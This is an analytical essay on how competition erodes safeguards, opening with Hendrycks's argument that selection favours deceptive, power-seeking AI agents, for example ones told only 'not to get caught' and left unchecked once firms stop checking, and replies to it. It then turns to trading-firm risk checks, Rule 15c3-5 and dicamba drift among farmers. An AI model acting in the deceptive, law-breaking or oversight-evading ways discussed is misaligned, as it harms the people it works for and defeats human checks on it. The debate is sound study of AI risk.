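*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the idea of selection to AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy those that sell. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system has intentions. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be deceptive and power-seeking.

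Hendrycks expects firms that use AI agents to give them goals together with side-constraints, such as an instruction never to break the law. He expects less responsible firms to use weaker constraints, such as an instruction not to get caught, and argues that their agents will generally do better because they have more options. He also expects firms that check their agents' work carefully to find nothing to correct for months or years, and then to stop checking. He argues that companies and countries that resist these changes will lose to those that don't.

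The point about options is correct only if using them does the firm little harm. An agent that may break the law when it seems safe will sometimes misjudge the risk, and the firm pays fines, loses clients or spends months repairing the damage. In the two-firm model, Hendrycks shows why *r* and *t* are positive but gives no reason to think that *h* is smaller than their sum. His prediction about oversight is more convincing, because few managers would keep paying people to check work that has never needed correcting, even though a long clean record can hide a harmful accident rate.

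Hendrycks also describes a case that doesn't require selection. In an imaginary war, leaders believe that using autonomous weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy uses them. They may rationally accept that risk. This is a deliberate response to a rival with an enormous transfer, and it takes effect within days, long before differences in growth or survival could matter.

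In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders decide which dogs reproduce and have often killed the ones that bite. People likewise decide which AI systems to release, copy and withdraw, and they have good reason to reject systems that deceive them. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems that copied themselves without human control would be dangerous, but they regard today's systems as domesticated.

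Boudry and Friederich also doubt that commercial competition generally makes technology less safe. Airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer, which they attribute to better engineering, regulation and passengers who care about safety. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of security failures exposed after the 1988 bombing of its flight over Lockerbie.

An airline passenger, however, both chooses the airline and bears the risk of a crash. A software firm's client usually can't see which permission mode the firm's agents run in, and so can't reward caution. Rivals who lose business to an aggressive firm have no influence over its choice. The comparison with aviation works for safety settings only if clients can observe the setting and would suffer from an accident, or if regulation and liability compensate where those conditions aren't met.

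Boudry and Friederich acknowledge a limit to their breeding analogy, which is that people have bred some dogs to fight and an army would select weapons for being lethal. A domesticated system does what its breeder wants, which may not be safe. A firm that wants its agents to work faster than a rival's will deliberately select for speed. Showing that humans are in control therefore answers the fear that AI will develop its own selfish drives, but it doesn't resolve a prisoner's dilemma between users, which arises from their deliberate choices.

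The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have objected that nobody is in charge of this breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), quotes their point that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which systems spread, and that markets may favour a quick launch over safety. He answers that thousands of independent farmers also bred medieval crops, and that breeders who want different things are less likely to produce a single dangerous type. This is a good answer for users with varied aims, but a poor one for firms that bid for the same clients, because they are all under pressure to be faster.

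Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that deliberate breeding can also go wrong by accident. A more useful system may be harder to control. People can judge a complex AI system only by its behavior, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Users who try a setting for a month may likewise miss the risk of rare accidents.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a more optimistic case in March 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. A consumer who likes one model is likely to buy the next from the same company, whose revenue then pays for more models of that kind. Cowen expects this to make AI more useful and more sycophantic, but he considers the pressure fairly benign overall. His main exception is the military, which wants AI that follows orders and can kill. Even there, he sees the danger in the people who give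 the orders rather than in the models' tendencies.

Cowen's argument is strongest when the harm falls on the buyer. Someone whose shopping agent orders the wrong things will switch to another. But a firm can be very satisfied with an agent that wins business from its rivals or overloads a server it shares with them, and the firm's money then funds more agents of that kind. This can happen even when the firm and its rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all of them would be better off if none used such agents.

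Cowen leaves open whether the models used in finance will develop more like consumer products or more like military ones. Trading firms resemble both kinds of buyer, since they often profit directly at other traders' expense but also lose a lot of money when their own systems make mistakes.

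## Trading firms and pre-trade risk checks

A firm that trades by algorithm can choose how many checks its orders must pass before they reach the exchange. Each check lowers the chance that a typing mistake or software fault causes an enormous unwanted trade. Each check also takes time, and a rival whose order arrives a few millionths of a second earlier may get the trade. By 2010 some firms had removed checks to save time, and that year the United States made a minimum set of checks mandatory.

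### How an order reaches the exchange

A trading firm's algorithm tracks prices and generates orders to buy or sell. American stock exchanges accept orders only from their members, who are registered brokers, so other firms trade under a broker's identification code. Their orders usually pass through the broker's computers on the way to the exchange. The exchange's matching engine pairs each buy order with a sell order, and a clearing house then settles the trade.

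A pre-trade risk check rejects an order that breaks a preset limit. The limits usually cover the price, the quantity and the total amount a firm can have at stake. A price check would stop a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. The trading firm, the broker and the exchange can each run such checks. A check on a firm's own server slows only that firm, while one at the exchange slows everyone who trades there equally, according to *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2012).

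Around 2010, a single pre-trade risk check took five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second), and a typical set took about 125. Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access* gives these industry averages, drawing on research by the consultancy Aite Group. The network connection took another 450 microseconds and the exchange's gateway 85, so the checks made up about a fifth of the total time.

| Route | Broker's checks | Typical delay in microseconds |
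|---|---|---|
| Through the broker's own systems | Yes | 4,000–8,000 |
| Straight to the exchange, filtered | Yes | 550–750 |
| Straight to the exchange, unfiltered | No | 250–350 |

The two direct routes differ by at least 200 microseconds, which is more than the checks took. Extra equipment or connections presumably account for the rest.

### Naked access

People in the industry called the unfiltered route "naked" access. The broker lent its identification code to a client, and the client's orders went to the exchange without any check by the broker. Clients could still run their own checks, and defenders of the practice told Lee's firm that clients typically did. But the broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code, including trades it didn't know about.

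The SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. It also calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

Trading firms competed for trades, and brokers competed for trading firms as clients. Lee notes that clients often paid more for filtered access, which favoured brokers that offered naked access. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, but the SEC warned that without a rule they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to start offering it. The SEC made this prediction in support of its own rule and did not name a broker that had changed its policy under such pressure.

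Most of the largest investment banks wanted compulsory checks, as did two smaller firms, Lime Brokerage and FTEN. Opponents of naked access argued that it was dangerous and gave the brokers who offered it an unfair advantage. If these opponents were already running checks themselves, their support for a rule is weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why microseconds are worth money

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the demand for speed to exchanges' practice of processing orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share at $100 when the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and everyone can see that the share is now worth $100.05. The seller tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. Whoever reaches the exchange first gets the five cents, even if they all saw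 the news at the same moment.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between sending an order and receiving the exchange's response. Firms that offer both to buy and to sell protect themselves by widening the gap between their two prices, and investors pay for that gap. Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges instead hold an auction every tenth of a second, so that orders arriving in the same interval compete on price.

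By the payoff test, the profit from winning such a race is almost entirely a transfer. If every firm's orders took 100 microseconds longer, someone would still take the outdated offer, and it would usually be the same firm. But a firm that slowed down alone would lose the race. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, still describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm must buy speed to avoid losing money on its own outdated offers.

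For years nobody could measure these races properly, because ordinary market data leave out failed orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this with the London Stock Exchange's message records, which Britain's financial regulator had the legal power to request. They cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, for the 350 largest listed companies. The paper counts a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

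Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth around $5 billion a year in total, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how close together two orders must be to count as a race.

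The usual winning margin in London was therefore about as long as a single risk check had taken in 2010. A firm that ran the full 125-microsecond set would have lost most of these races to a rival that ran none. Races were slower in 2010, when firms commonly measured them in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), so they would have lost fewer trades by running the same checks. The London records show how much a firm can lose through a small delay, but not which firms ran which checks. Firms also get faster by buying microwave links, better cables and specialised chips, none of which requires them to give up a safeguard.

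Exchanges have little reason to end the race themselves. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2019) that competition keeps trading fees low, but that exchanges earn extra profits by selling speed, for example by renting out server space close to the matching engine. Outsiders also can't easily check how intense the race is elsewhere. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago exchange operator CME, points out that CME's public data still omit the failed attempts that would reveal a race.

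### What firms did with their checks

The best evidence that firms gave up checks for speed comes from the Chicago Fed's 2012 study, based on interviews with more than 30 market participants, including trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology suppliers. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems ran fewer pre-trade checks on some strategies than on others, and said they did so to reduce delay.

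Brokers felt the same pressure. Some advertised how quickly they could check a client's orders, which gave them a reason to check less thoroughly. Others ran no checks of their own and relied on the exchange's checks, which didn't stop every mistaken order.

Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, had experienced at least one algorithm running out of control. So had every exchange and two of the four clearing brokers, which guarantee their clients' trades. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes, so the interviews don't show that missing checks were to blame. A few firms said they would adjust old code and put it into live trading within minutes. One firm added checks after its first incident but had a second because someone introduced a new bug while fixing the original fault.

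Participants at every level told the researchers that they looked to regulators to set best practices and monitor whether firms followed them. This resembles support for a binding rule, and it is more persuasive than the large banks' support because it came partly from firms that had cut their own risk checks. But best practices can be much milder than a rule, and nobody asked these firms whether they would accept a specific delay.

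In February 2008 a trader at the futures broker MF Global made unauthorised trades outside normal hours, on a terminal meant for major customers' business, and the firm lost $141.5 million. According to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), one failure was that MF Global had removed its trade limits to increase trading speed. It is less clear whether the firm did so because it feared losing clients to faster brokers.

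Accidents can also hurt firms that have kept their own checks. In September 2008, one market participant's mistaken orders sent Google's share price down by as much as 93%, and many trades had to be cancelled. In 2007, a Credit Suisse trader changed an algorithm's settings and started a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes, which severely slowed traffic for everyone else.

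These facts fit a prisoner's dilemma among firms that race for the same trades. Skipping a check produces little real gain but can transfer a lot of money from rivals to the firm, and accidents harm both the firm and its rivals. None of these studies compares accident rates with and without the checks, so the expected loss from accidents is still a guess.

### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in January 2010 and adopted it later that year. Brokers had to comply by July 2011. The rule requires any broker with access to a stock exchange or similar trading venue to run automatic checks on orders before sending them. The checks must reject orders that would take a client over its credit limit or the broker over its capital limit. They must also catch orders with implausible prices or sizes, apparent duplicates, and orders that would break existing trading rules.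 The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The limits apply to orders sent, even those that haven't traded yet, because a fast algorithm can build up a huge exposure before anyone sees the results. Since some strategies cancel most of their orders, the SEC allows brokers to count such orders at less than full value if a reliable model predicts that few will trade.

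The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy software from an outside supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the client, and the client can't adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that a client in charge of the checks would be policing itself, while the broker would bear the immediate financial risk. The main exception is for clients that are registered brokers themselves. The first broker can give such a client control of certain regulatory checks through a written contract if the client knows the final customer better, but the first broker remains responsible.

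The rule sets no numerical limits, so a broker that serves small savers can use very different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. This flexibility makes the rule easier to apply, but it also allows brokers to compete by setting loose limits.

Nearly all of the 47 comment letters the SEC received supported the rule's general aim. The main objections concerned small firms. Some commenters said that naked access let small brokers match the speed of larger rivals with direct connections to the exchanges, and that sponsored access let them pool orders to qualify for volume discounts. Another said that the extra delay would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless. Several predicted that small firms would leave the market and that investors would have less choice.

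The SEC accepted that the rule might hurt small brokers and lead some to merge, but judged that protecting the market justified this. It added that the ban on naked access would apply to every broker, large or small. A universal ban removes the fear of losing business to a rival that still offers naked access, but it doesn't resolve the complaint of a small firm that used such access to make up for a slower connection. That firm could lose from the rule even if most of its competitors gain.

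Commenters also disagreed about whether the rule should cover a broker's trading on its own account. One warned against favouring such trading over client business. An exemption would have let brokers skip checks that their clients' orders had to pass, and so beat their clients to trades. The SEC applied the rule to both brokers' own trades and their clients' orders.

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost the 1,375 affected brokers about $114 million to introduce and $113 million a year to maintain, or a little over $80,000 per broker in each case. Commenters estimated that the technology alone would cost a firm $500,000 to more than $2 million a year if it had to build or buy a system. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers already had most of the required checks.

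### Faster checks and continuing accidents

FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC, says in its guide *Market Access* that the rule has effectively prohibited naked access. Its January 2025 oversight report still included findings on how brokers comply. The rule doesn't cover futures, for which a separate regulator adopted risk rules in April 2012. The SEC rule also doesn't stop a client from cutting its own checks if its broker runs the required ones, which may be why the Chicago Fed still found firms cutting their own checks in 2012.

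Suppliers soon offered specialised chips to speed up the required checks. Flanagan (2012), in *Trading Technology Tunes Into Intricacies of Market Access Rule*, reported that these chips ran the checks in nanoseconds (billionths of a second), with "near zero impact" on delay. The article is trade press coverage of products for sale and gives no measurements. But if the full set of checks took one microsecond instead of 125, the delay would be well below the usual winning margin in London three years later, and a firm would have much less to gain by skipping checks.

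The rule was not the only cause of this. Brokers that sold filtered access already had a reason to make their checks faster, because their clients wanted speed. But once naked access was gone, brokers that wanted to attract the fastest traders had to offer quick checks or loose ones.

Serious accidents continued after the compliance date. On 1 August 2012, more than a year later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly went bankrupt. According to UNSW CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a known coding defect kept the firm's order-routing system from recognising when orders had been filled. The system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC's order, which Courthouse News quotes, puts the final loss at over $460 million.

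Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed its controls. These failings differ from removing safeguards to gain speed, so the case is better evidence of how much an accident can cost than of pressure from rivals. The Chicago Fed suggested that a cap on the number of orders sent in a given period, or a "kill switch" that stops trading, might have limited the loss.

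The penalty added less than 3% to Knight's losses from the accident. Three large online brokers that were clients of the firm also stopped sending it trades for a time.

Even a loss of this size might not deter the fastest firms. If races everywhere were as concentrated as in London, each of the six leading firms would win about 14% of the $5 billion at stake, or roughly $680 million a year before the costs of competing. If a slow check made such a firm lose every race, skipping the check would pay even with one accident as costly as Knight's every year, provided the firm survived it. Most firms win far less than this, and faster hardware has reduced the trade-off between speed and checking.

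In 2024 British regulators penalised Citigroup's London trading arm over a trader's input error. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024). The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

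No check was set to reject the whole order, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA fine Citigroup £61m*. Citigroup had plenty of other checks, but it left an important one, a pop-up alert, to the discretion of the trader who had made the mistake. The trader dismissed the alert, and the system did not require anyone to scroll through all its warnings first. The FCA (2024), which regulates financial firms' conduct, fined Citigroup about £27.8 million. The PRA, which regulates banks' soundness, fined it another £33.9 million, partly for breaking the PRA's rule on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024). Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. The regulators blamed poor design and slow monitoring, so the case provides little evidence about rivalry.

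### Did firms expect someone else to pay?

A trading firm might skip checks because it expects others to bear most of the cost of an accident. If a firm with $10 million in capital loses $100 million, its owners lose at most $10 million, and its clearing broker is responsible for the rest. If the broker fails too, the clearing house can draw on a pool of money contributed by its other members.

The Chicago Fed's 2010 article describes an American firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to notice and call its clearing bank, which hadn't noticed either. Once the firm's capital was gone, any further losses would have fallen on someone else.

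Shifting losses in this way lowers a firm's own expected loss, but the firm still needs a reason to skip the checks. It might save money, since filtered access often cost more, and it would benefit from that even without rivals. It might also win more races to trade before other firms. A firm with little capital could have both motives, which makes it hard to say how much of its behaviour is due to rivalry.

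The 2012 interviews suggest that speed mattered a great deal. The firms ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others, and gave delay as the reason. They may have preferred that explanation to admitting that they were gambling with their brokers' money. But a firm that skipped checks only because others would pay for its accidents would have had a reason to skip them on every strategy. That motive could explain the difference between strategies only if the lightly checked ones were also the most likely to lose more than the firm's capital.

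Brokers' behaviour is even harder to explain by loss-shifting alone. Many brokers offered naked access even though it exposed them to their clients' losses. Competition for clients is a plausible reason, although brokers may also have trusted their clients' systems, which they said they examined carefully beforehand. MF Global removed its limits even though it was liable for any resulting losses, and it later had to pay for them.

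Some brokers may have relied on the exchange to catch mistakes. If the exchange's checks work well, a second set adds little protection, so skipping it may be reasonable. But one exchange told Chicago Fed researchers that it could detect an errant algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that slowly built up a large position.

Rule 15c3-5 addressed both rivalry and loss-shifting, so the end of naked access doesn't show which explanation matters most. The rule applied to every broker, so none could win clients by offering naked access, and it gave control of the checks to brokers, who would have to cover a client's losses. Comparing well-capitalised and thinly capitalised firms in the same races would be more informative. If both skipped checks equally often, loss-shifting would be an unlikely explanation.

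## Farmers and drifting herbicide

Soybean farmers hardly compete with their neighbours for customers. The market is so large that one farm's harvest has no visible effect on the price, so a farmer who switches to a stronger herbicide takes no business from the farm next door. But the herbicide can drift across the boundary and damage the crop there. Over the past decade, many American farmers have bought seed that survives a herbicide called dicamba, and some say they did so because their neighbours were spraying it.

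### How dicamba damages ordinary soybeans

Dicamba imitates a plant hormone and makes broadleaf plants grow uncontrollably until they die. Farmers have used it since the 1960s, according to Nebraska Extension (2026), the advisory service of the state's public university. Maize and wheat are grasses and mostly withstand it. Soybeans and cotton don't, so for decades farmers could use dicamba to clear weeds from a field before planting these crops but had to stop once the crops came up.

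Monsanto, a seed company that Bayer bought in 2018, engineered cotton and soybeans to tolerate the herbicide dicamba and released the seeds in 2015 and 2016. Farmers who plant them can spray dicamba "over the top", onto the growing crop, and kill only the weeds. Many farmers wanted this because weeds had become resistant to glyphosate, the herbicide they had relied on since the 1990s.

The US Environmental Protection Agency, which licenses pesticides, explains in *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* that wind can carry off droplets of the herbicide dicamba during spraying, and that dicamba can also evaporate from the crop and drift for several days afterwards. The leaves of exposed soybeans curl into cups, and the harvest may shrink. In *Survey of Nebraska Farmers’ Adoption of Dicamba-Resistant Soybean Technology*, Werle, Oliveira and colleagues cite an analysis in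 which droplet drift reduced soybean yields by 3.7% when it occurred early in the season and by 8.7% when it occurred during flowering.

Tolerant seed protects a crop from dicamba no matter who sprayed it, so a farmer may buy it as insurance. Alabama Public Radio's *Is Fear Driving Sales Of Monsanto's Dicamba-Proof Soybeans?* gives the example of Randy Brazel, who grows soybeans in Missouri and Tennessee. Brazel had already ordered other seed when a friend on a neighbouring farm phoned to say he would "have to go dicamba". Brazel cancelled the order, bought tolerant seed and phoned his other neighbours to warn them, expecting that they would have to switch too.

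In the payoff test, the transfer is close to zero, drift damage is the spillover harm, and the tolerant seed protects whoever buys it. This can produce a coordination game, in which farmers would all be content with ordinary seed but none can safely go back to it alone. However, farmers with resistant weeds may want dicamba whatever their neighbours do. Buying the seed also harms nobody unless the buyer sprays dicamba. If defensive buyers never sprayed, each purchase would leave one fewer farmer vulnerable to drift and wouldn't increase the pressure on the rest.

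### A game between two neighbours

*Farmers' dilemma* (Lancaster, Griffin and colleagues, 2020), a Kansas State University publication for farmers and their advisers, describes a game between two neighbours, Defensive Dan and Sprayer Sue. Dan manages weeds well without dicamba and doesn't intend to spray it, but he has to choose whether to plant seed that tolerates it. Sue will spray dicamba, and either keeps it on her own field or lets it drift. The scores for each outcome are relative values, not dollar amounts, and cover yield, costs and reputation.

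| | Sue prevents drift | Sue lets it drift |
|---|---|---|
| Dan plants other seed | Dan 5, Sue 3 | Dan 1, Sue 5 |
| Dan plants tolerant seed | Dan 3, Sue 3 | Dan 3, Sue 5 |

Sue gets 5 instead of 3 by spraying without much care, whichever seed Dan plants. Dan can foresee this, so he buys the tolerant seed and gets 3 instead of 1. Neither can then do better by changing only their own choice.

Sue already has her best possible score, so no other outcome would be better for both farmers, and this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Dan would vote for a rule against drift and Sue would vote against it. The rule would move two points from Sue to Dan and leave their combined score at 8. The argument for it would have to be that Sue has no right to impose the two-point loss on Dan.

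A fine for damaging Dan's crop may not change much. If the fine is one point, Sue still prefers to let the spray drift. If it is two points or more, there are two stable outcomes. In one, Dan plants other seed and Sue takes care. In the other, Dan plants tolerant seed and Sue doesn't take care, because she can't damage his crop and so never pays the fine. The fine has turned the conflict into something like a coordination game, so a district where farmers already plant tolerant seed could stay that way.

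Compensation works better in this game because the money goes to Dan. Suppose Sue has to pay him 3 points if she damages his crop. He then gets 4 even if she does, more than the 3 he gets from tolerant seed, so he plants other seed whatever he expects her to do. Sue takes care, since letting the spray drift would now leave her with 2. But Dan can collect only if he can show that the dicamba came from Sue's field.

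### Testing the explanation with wind direction

Farmers also copy successful neighbours, so a cluster of farms with tolerant seed doesn't prove that anyone bought it out of fear of drift. *Yes, in your backyard* (Missirian, 2024), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses wind direction to separate the two explanations, because farmers can learn from neighbours in any direction but dicamba drifts only downwind.

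No public record shows where farmers planted the seed, so Missirian infers it from estimates of how much dicamba each county used. A model based on 2008–2014 data predicts a county's normal use from its area of cropland, wheat and pasture. A county counts as an adopter if it used at least about 1,400 kilograms more than predicted. Wind records for June, when soybeans are vulnerable and farmers are spraying, show which counties lie upwind, downwind or to the side of each other. Missirian then tests whether, among about 2,600 counties, those with an adopter in one of these directions in 2016 were more likely to be adopters in 2017.

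| Position of the 2016 adopter | Chance that a county was an adopter in 2017 |
|---|---|
| None in these directions | About 29% |
| Upwind | About 57% |
| Downwind | About 44% |
| To the side | About 33% |

The paper describes these effects as increases of 28% and 15%, but they are percentage-point increases. An upwind adopter roughly doubled a county's chance of adopting. Missirian attributes the downwind effect to the wind's tendency to blow back and forth along the same line. A neighbor that is downwind on average is often upwind on a particular day, so its herbicide can still reach the county.

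The comparison with counties to the side is the weak point. If adoption spread by word of mouth, those counties should matter as much as the others, and Missirian concludes that they don't matter at all. But the estimate is imprecise, presumably because few counties had adopters only to the side. The paper's coefficients allow anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 30, which includes an effect as large as the upwind one.

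Dicamba use is also a flawed measure of adoption. Dodson, Wechsler and colleagues (2021) note in *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Dicamba-Tolerant Cotton Seeds is Prevalent* that EPA first approved over-the-top spraying on cotton in November 2016, after that year's growing season. Unusually high use in 2016 must therefore have come from unapproved spraying or from dicamba's older uses. The measure also misses farmers who bought the seed only for protection and never sprayed. If fear of drift does explain the result, many of the farmers who feared it must have later sprayed dicamba themselves, which would have put their own neighbours under pressure.

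Missirian argues that some buyers did hold back from spraying. Dividing the extra dicamba used in 2017 by the area of tolerant crops gives about 0.5 kilograms per hectare, well below the 1.2 kilograms a farmer could apply in two sprayings. But one spraying uses 0.56 kilograms, so the average would be the same if nearly everyone sprayed once.

Drift may also have changed what farmers grew. Farmers in counties downwind of an adopter switched about 1,850 more hectares from crops with no tolerant variety to soybeans or cotton. Soybean yields in these counties didn't measurably fall. Missirian suggests that better weed control on some farms offset the damage on others, but this can't be confirmed from county averages.

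### How far defensive buying could spread

A simulation of soybean farming in Missouri follows the process from farm to farm. Each simulated farmer has an 80-acre field with up to four neighbours and plants whichever seed pays more. Without drift, the two kinds of seed are equally profitable on average, so half the farmers prefer each. The damage figures come from two real fields, where losses were heavy within about 500 feet of the spraying and fell quickly beyond that. One neighbour with tolerant seed reduces an ordinary field's yield by about 19%. Profit margins are so small that losing even 10% of the yield would remove nearly half the profit.

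In a county with 17% of its land in soybeans, fear of drift raises the share of farmers planting tolerant seed from 50% to 76.5%, so more than a quarter of farmers buy seed they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. Nearly all farmers end up with tolerant seed if soybeans cover 55% of the land, but hardly any are pushed into it at 7%. Fear of drift has the largest effect when few farmers want dicamba for its own sake. If only 16% would choose tolerant seed without drift, 60% still end up planting it.

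In the simulated market, adoption in the 17% county settles at 76.5% wherever it starts, so the market isn't a coordination game. If all the farmers agreed to return to ordinary seed, those who preferred dicamba would soon leave the agreement, and drift from their fields would push others to follow. A one-off agreement can last only where almost everyone would rather do without dicamba.

The simulation treats every farmer with tolerant seed as a source of drift, which exaggerates the spread if many defensive buyers don't spray. But it leaves out the vapour that rises days after spraying and can travel much further than 500 feet.

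### Bayer's explanation

Bayer says that farmers buy the seed solely because it gives them better weed control and higher yields. The evidence for weed control is good. Werle and colleagues surveyed 312 Nebraska farmers in August and September 2017, the first season in which farmers could buy dicamba-tolerant soybeans and legally spray them with dicamba. Of the 76 users who answered the question, 93% said the technology had significantly improved their weed control. They had sprayed dicamba on about 80% of the tolerant crop, so most of it was not planted only as protection against drift from neighbors' fields.

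USDA Economic Research Service's *Soybean farmers in States with more glyphosate-tolerant weed species* (2019) reports that farmers planted dicamba-tolerant seed on 43% of the country's soybean land in 2018. The share was higher in Mississippi (79%) and Tennessee (71%), where glyphosate was failing against more kinds of weed. But heavy spraying in those states would also have caused more drift, so some of the difference may come from farmers protecting their crops from their neighbors' spray.

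The claim about yields is weaker. In trials across Arkansas, tolerant varieties averaged 71.3 bushels an acre and competing varieties averaged 71.0. These trials don't show what happens on a farm overrun by resistant weeds, where better control could save much of the crop.

At least some farmers bought dicamba-tolerant seed partly to protect their crops from drift, so Bayer's word "solely" is wrong for them. Brent Henderson, an Arkansas grower whose soybeans showed signs of dicamba exposure in 2017, told Alabama Public Radio that the tolerant seed was "insurance" for the next year. FERN, an American food and farming news service, reported that many growers in southeastern Missouri had switched to avoid a third season of damage. Nobody has measured how common this motive is. The Nebraska farmers expected to raise the tolerant share of their soybeans from about 19% to 50% in 2018, but the survey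 had no question about their reasons.

It did find that farmers had reason to fear drift. About half the respondents had seen dicamba damage in their own ordinary soybeans, affecting 13% of the area. Only 18% of those who had sprayed dicamba on tolerant soybeans thought they had harmed a neighbour's soybeans. Both figures could be accurate, because one careless farmer can damage several neighbours' crops, but sprayers may also not know where their dicamba goes. Of the farmers with damage, 30% blamed dicamba sprayed on maize, which would have continued without the new seed.

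Reports of damage then fell. State officials were investigating about 1,400 cases in July 2017 and just over 600 a year later, although the area of tolerant soybeans had doubled, according to the Irish Farmers Journal (2018). Bayer attributes the drop to better training, while its critics say fewer vulnerable fields were left to damage. FERN's report partly supports the critics, because damage to vegetables, trees and other plants with no tolerant variety seemed more common than the year before.

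### Two treadmills

Farmers can also feel forced to adopt a technology even when nothing drifts onto their land. The economist Willard Cochrane described how this happens in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958). Suppose every farm grows 100 tonnes of grain at a cost of $9 a tonne and sells it for $10, earning $100. A new machine cuts the cost to $8, and the first farmer to buy one earns $200. As others follow and expand, the extra grain pushes the price down to $8.50. A farmer with the machine now earns $50 on 100 tonnes, and one without it loses $50. Cochrane called this a treadmill because farmers have to keep adopting new methods just to stay in business, while most of the benefit goes to the people who buy the food.

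The farmers in this example would all vote to ban the machine, since it cuts each farmer's earnings from $100 to $50. But buyers save $150 on each farm's original 100 tonnes, three times what the farmer loses. Unlike a ban on dicamba drift, which would protect food crops, a ban on the machine would mainly keep food expensive.

Spraying kills the susceptible insects or weeds and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Insecticides also kill the spiders, wasps and beetles that eat pests, so farmers need to spray more the following year. This cycle is called the pesticide treadmill. Clevo Wilson and Clem Tisdell (2001), in *Why Farmers Continue to Use Pesticides Despite Environmental, Health and Sustainability Costs*, argue that it locks farmers into spraying, since those who stop face heavy losses at once because the pests' natural enemies take time to return.

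| Mechanism | What hurts a farmer who holds out | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Herbicide from other farms | Farms nearby, mainly along the wind's path |
| Cochrane's treadmill | A lower price for the crop | Everyone who sells that crop |
| Pesticide treadmill | Resistant pests and fewer natural enemies | Farms that share the pests, including those that spray |

All three could affect the same soybean grower. Years of spraying glyphosate bred resistant weeds that made dicamba attractive, so the pesticide treadmill explains much of the demand that Bayer describes. That treadmill has started again with dicamba. By 2019, researchers in Kansas had confirmed dicamba resistance in Palmer amaranth, one of the worst weeds. Neither treadmill explains why the wind would matter, because a fall in soybean prices affects every county equally, and so would a pest that spread in all directions.

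### Spraying rules and dicamba's legal status

The simplest rule against drift is a cutoff date for spraying. Later in the season, hot weather makes dicamba evaporate faster, and soybeans are more sensitive once they flower. In 2019 most cotton states allowed spraying until 60 days after planting. Arkansas stopped it on 25 May and parts of Louisiana on 15 June, while Georgia allowed it until a week before harvest. Dodson and colleagues report that farmers sprayed 16% of tolerant cotton after planting in Arkansas, 23% in Louisiana and 57% in Georgia. Early cutoff dates probably account for much of the gap, though the states also differ in their weeds and weather.

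National rules were less successful. The EPA tightened the label, the legally binding instructions on the product, in 2018 and set nationwide cut-off dates in 2020, but it still received about 3,300 reports of drift in 2019 and 3,500 in 2021. Better spraying might not stop defensive buying. In the Missouri simulation, halving the damage from drift doesn't reduce the number of farmers pushed into tolerant seed, because the remaining damage still wipes out the advantage of the seed they prefer. Even cutting the damage by 90% only halves the number.

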